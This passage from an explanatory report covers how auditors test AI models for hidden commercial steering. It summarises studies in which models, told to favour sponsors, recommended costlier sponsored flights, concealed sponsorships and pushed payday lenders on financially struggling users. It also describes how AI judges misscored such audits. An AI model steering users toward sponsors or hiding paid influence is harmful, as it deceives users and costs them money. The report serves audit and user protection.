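A practical weakness of these comparisons is that they need a version of the assistant without steering. Researchers can build one for an experiment, but only the company can provide one for a commercial assistant, so outsiders need the company to cooperate, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it. The comparisons also measure average effects, so they can show that an assistant moves purchases towards one brand but not which customers it influenced.

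### Testing what a model recommends

An auditor can test a model without human participants by giving it situations in which the user's interests and the company's differ, and counting how often its answers favour the company.

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models this way. They based their criteria for what counts as favouring the company on advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as saying enough and keeping to the point. They listed seven kinds of conflict, including recommending an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one and hiding that a product is sponsored.

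In the main test, a user asked a model acting as a flight-booking assistant for help. The model's instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines that paid commission. It could recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline would not affect the results.

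Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Two friends who compared the advice they received might find that it differed, but neither would know why.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether these answers made the sponsorship clear.

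| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it offered a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The models that favoured the sponsor least were not the most likely to disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often than the other models in the table, and when its reasoning was on, it never described a sponsored alternative more favourably than the flight the user had asked for. But when it did offer an alternative, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship, so a user would have had no way to tell that advertising had played any part in the answer.

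Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's answers, so fact-checking would not have revealed the promotion. On average, the models hid the price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time.

The most serious result came from trials in which a user with money troubles asked for advice. The models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model recommended these lenders in more than 60% of trials except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in 1% at most.

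Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told Yashee in an interview for *The Indian Express* that an advertisement in a chatbot's answer could be a single phrase or begin in the middle of a sentence. He also said that regulators would find it hard to oversee advertisements that the chatbot writes afresh each time. An auditor has an advantage over any user, who sees only one of these answers. The auditor can ask the same question 100 times, change only the sponsor, and check whether the advice changes to favor the sponsor.

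Comparing descriptions in transcripts can reveal even subtle selling. Salvi and colleagues compared how the bookshop models described sponsored and other books on seven measures of language, and found almost no difference in the neutral chat. In the subtle sell, the models used more confident language about the sponsored book and wrote an average of 29 more words about it, despite instructions to keep the descriptions similar in length. Most shoppers reported no bias in these conversations, but anyone who knew which books were sponsored could have measured it.

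### What can go wrong with an audit

Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so their results show how models behave when asked to favour a sponsor, not how often companies ask them to. An auditor would need to see a company's real instructions and records to find that out, and Salvi and colleagues note that audits are difficult without them. The flights were also an unusually clear case, because one option was much cheaper and otherwise similar. When an assistant recommends one novel over another, an auditor has no correct answer to compare the recommendation with.

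An audit can also give badly wrong numbers without anyone noticing. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of which were not in the original study. At first, models appeared to recommend the sponsored flight in only 4.7% of trials. This figure was wrong because the AI judge had run out of space for its reasoning before it gave a verdict, so the program recorded every answer as unclear.

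In another test, the judge read the model's private reasoning as well as its answer to the user. The reasoning contained the word "sponsoring", so the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed. As a result, the judge classified only 3% of answers as hiding the sponsorship, while the original study had found about 96% for comparable models.

After fixing these errors, Maier and colleagues found that the ten new models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81% by model. This supports the original finding that the behaviour is common and varies widely.

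Maier and colleagues' result on payday loans is less secure. They report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, but they counted as promotion any answer that contained a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would have counted too. They estimate from 30 answers that fewer than 2% of cases were errors of this kind, but 30 answers are too few to establish such a low rate.

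### Using reports to decide what to test

An auditor finds only the problems she thinks to test for. Users encounter many more situations than any researcher could invent, so their reports can still help her decide where to look. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a user asked the chatbot whether it was a company's "spokesbot". The question identified a company and suggested a test, though it didn't prove that the company had paid.

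The auditor could ask the assistant for similar advice many times, record how often it mentions that company, and compare the rate with other assistants'. If she can see the assistant's instructions, she can check them for a sponsor. At this stage, it doesn't matter much that most reports are wrong. If a report that names a product has a one in four chance of being right, testing four such reports will find one real case on average, and each test may take only an afternoon.

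She would still need another way to choose some of her tests, because the best-hidden influence produces the fewest reports. Testing a random sample of subjects, including ones nobody has complained about, would give her some chance of finding it.

Users can also protect themselves without detecting the influence. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table before its recommendation. This reduced recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten newer models, and from 53.0% to zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

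The request probably works because a table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. It might help less with mattresses or novels, where the differences are matters of judgement and the model decides how to fill in the table. The sponsorship instructions in these tests were also mild. A company could tell its model to leave the best alternative out of the table, so that the user compares only the options the company wants her to see.
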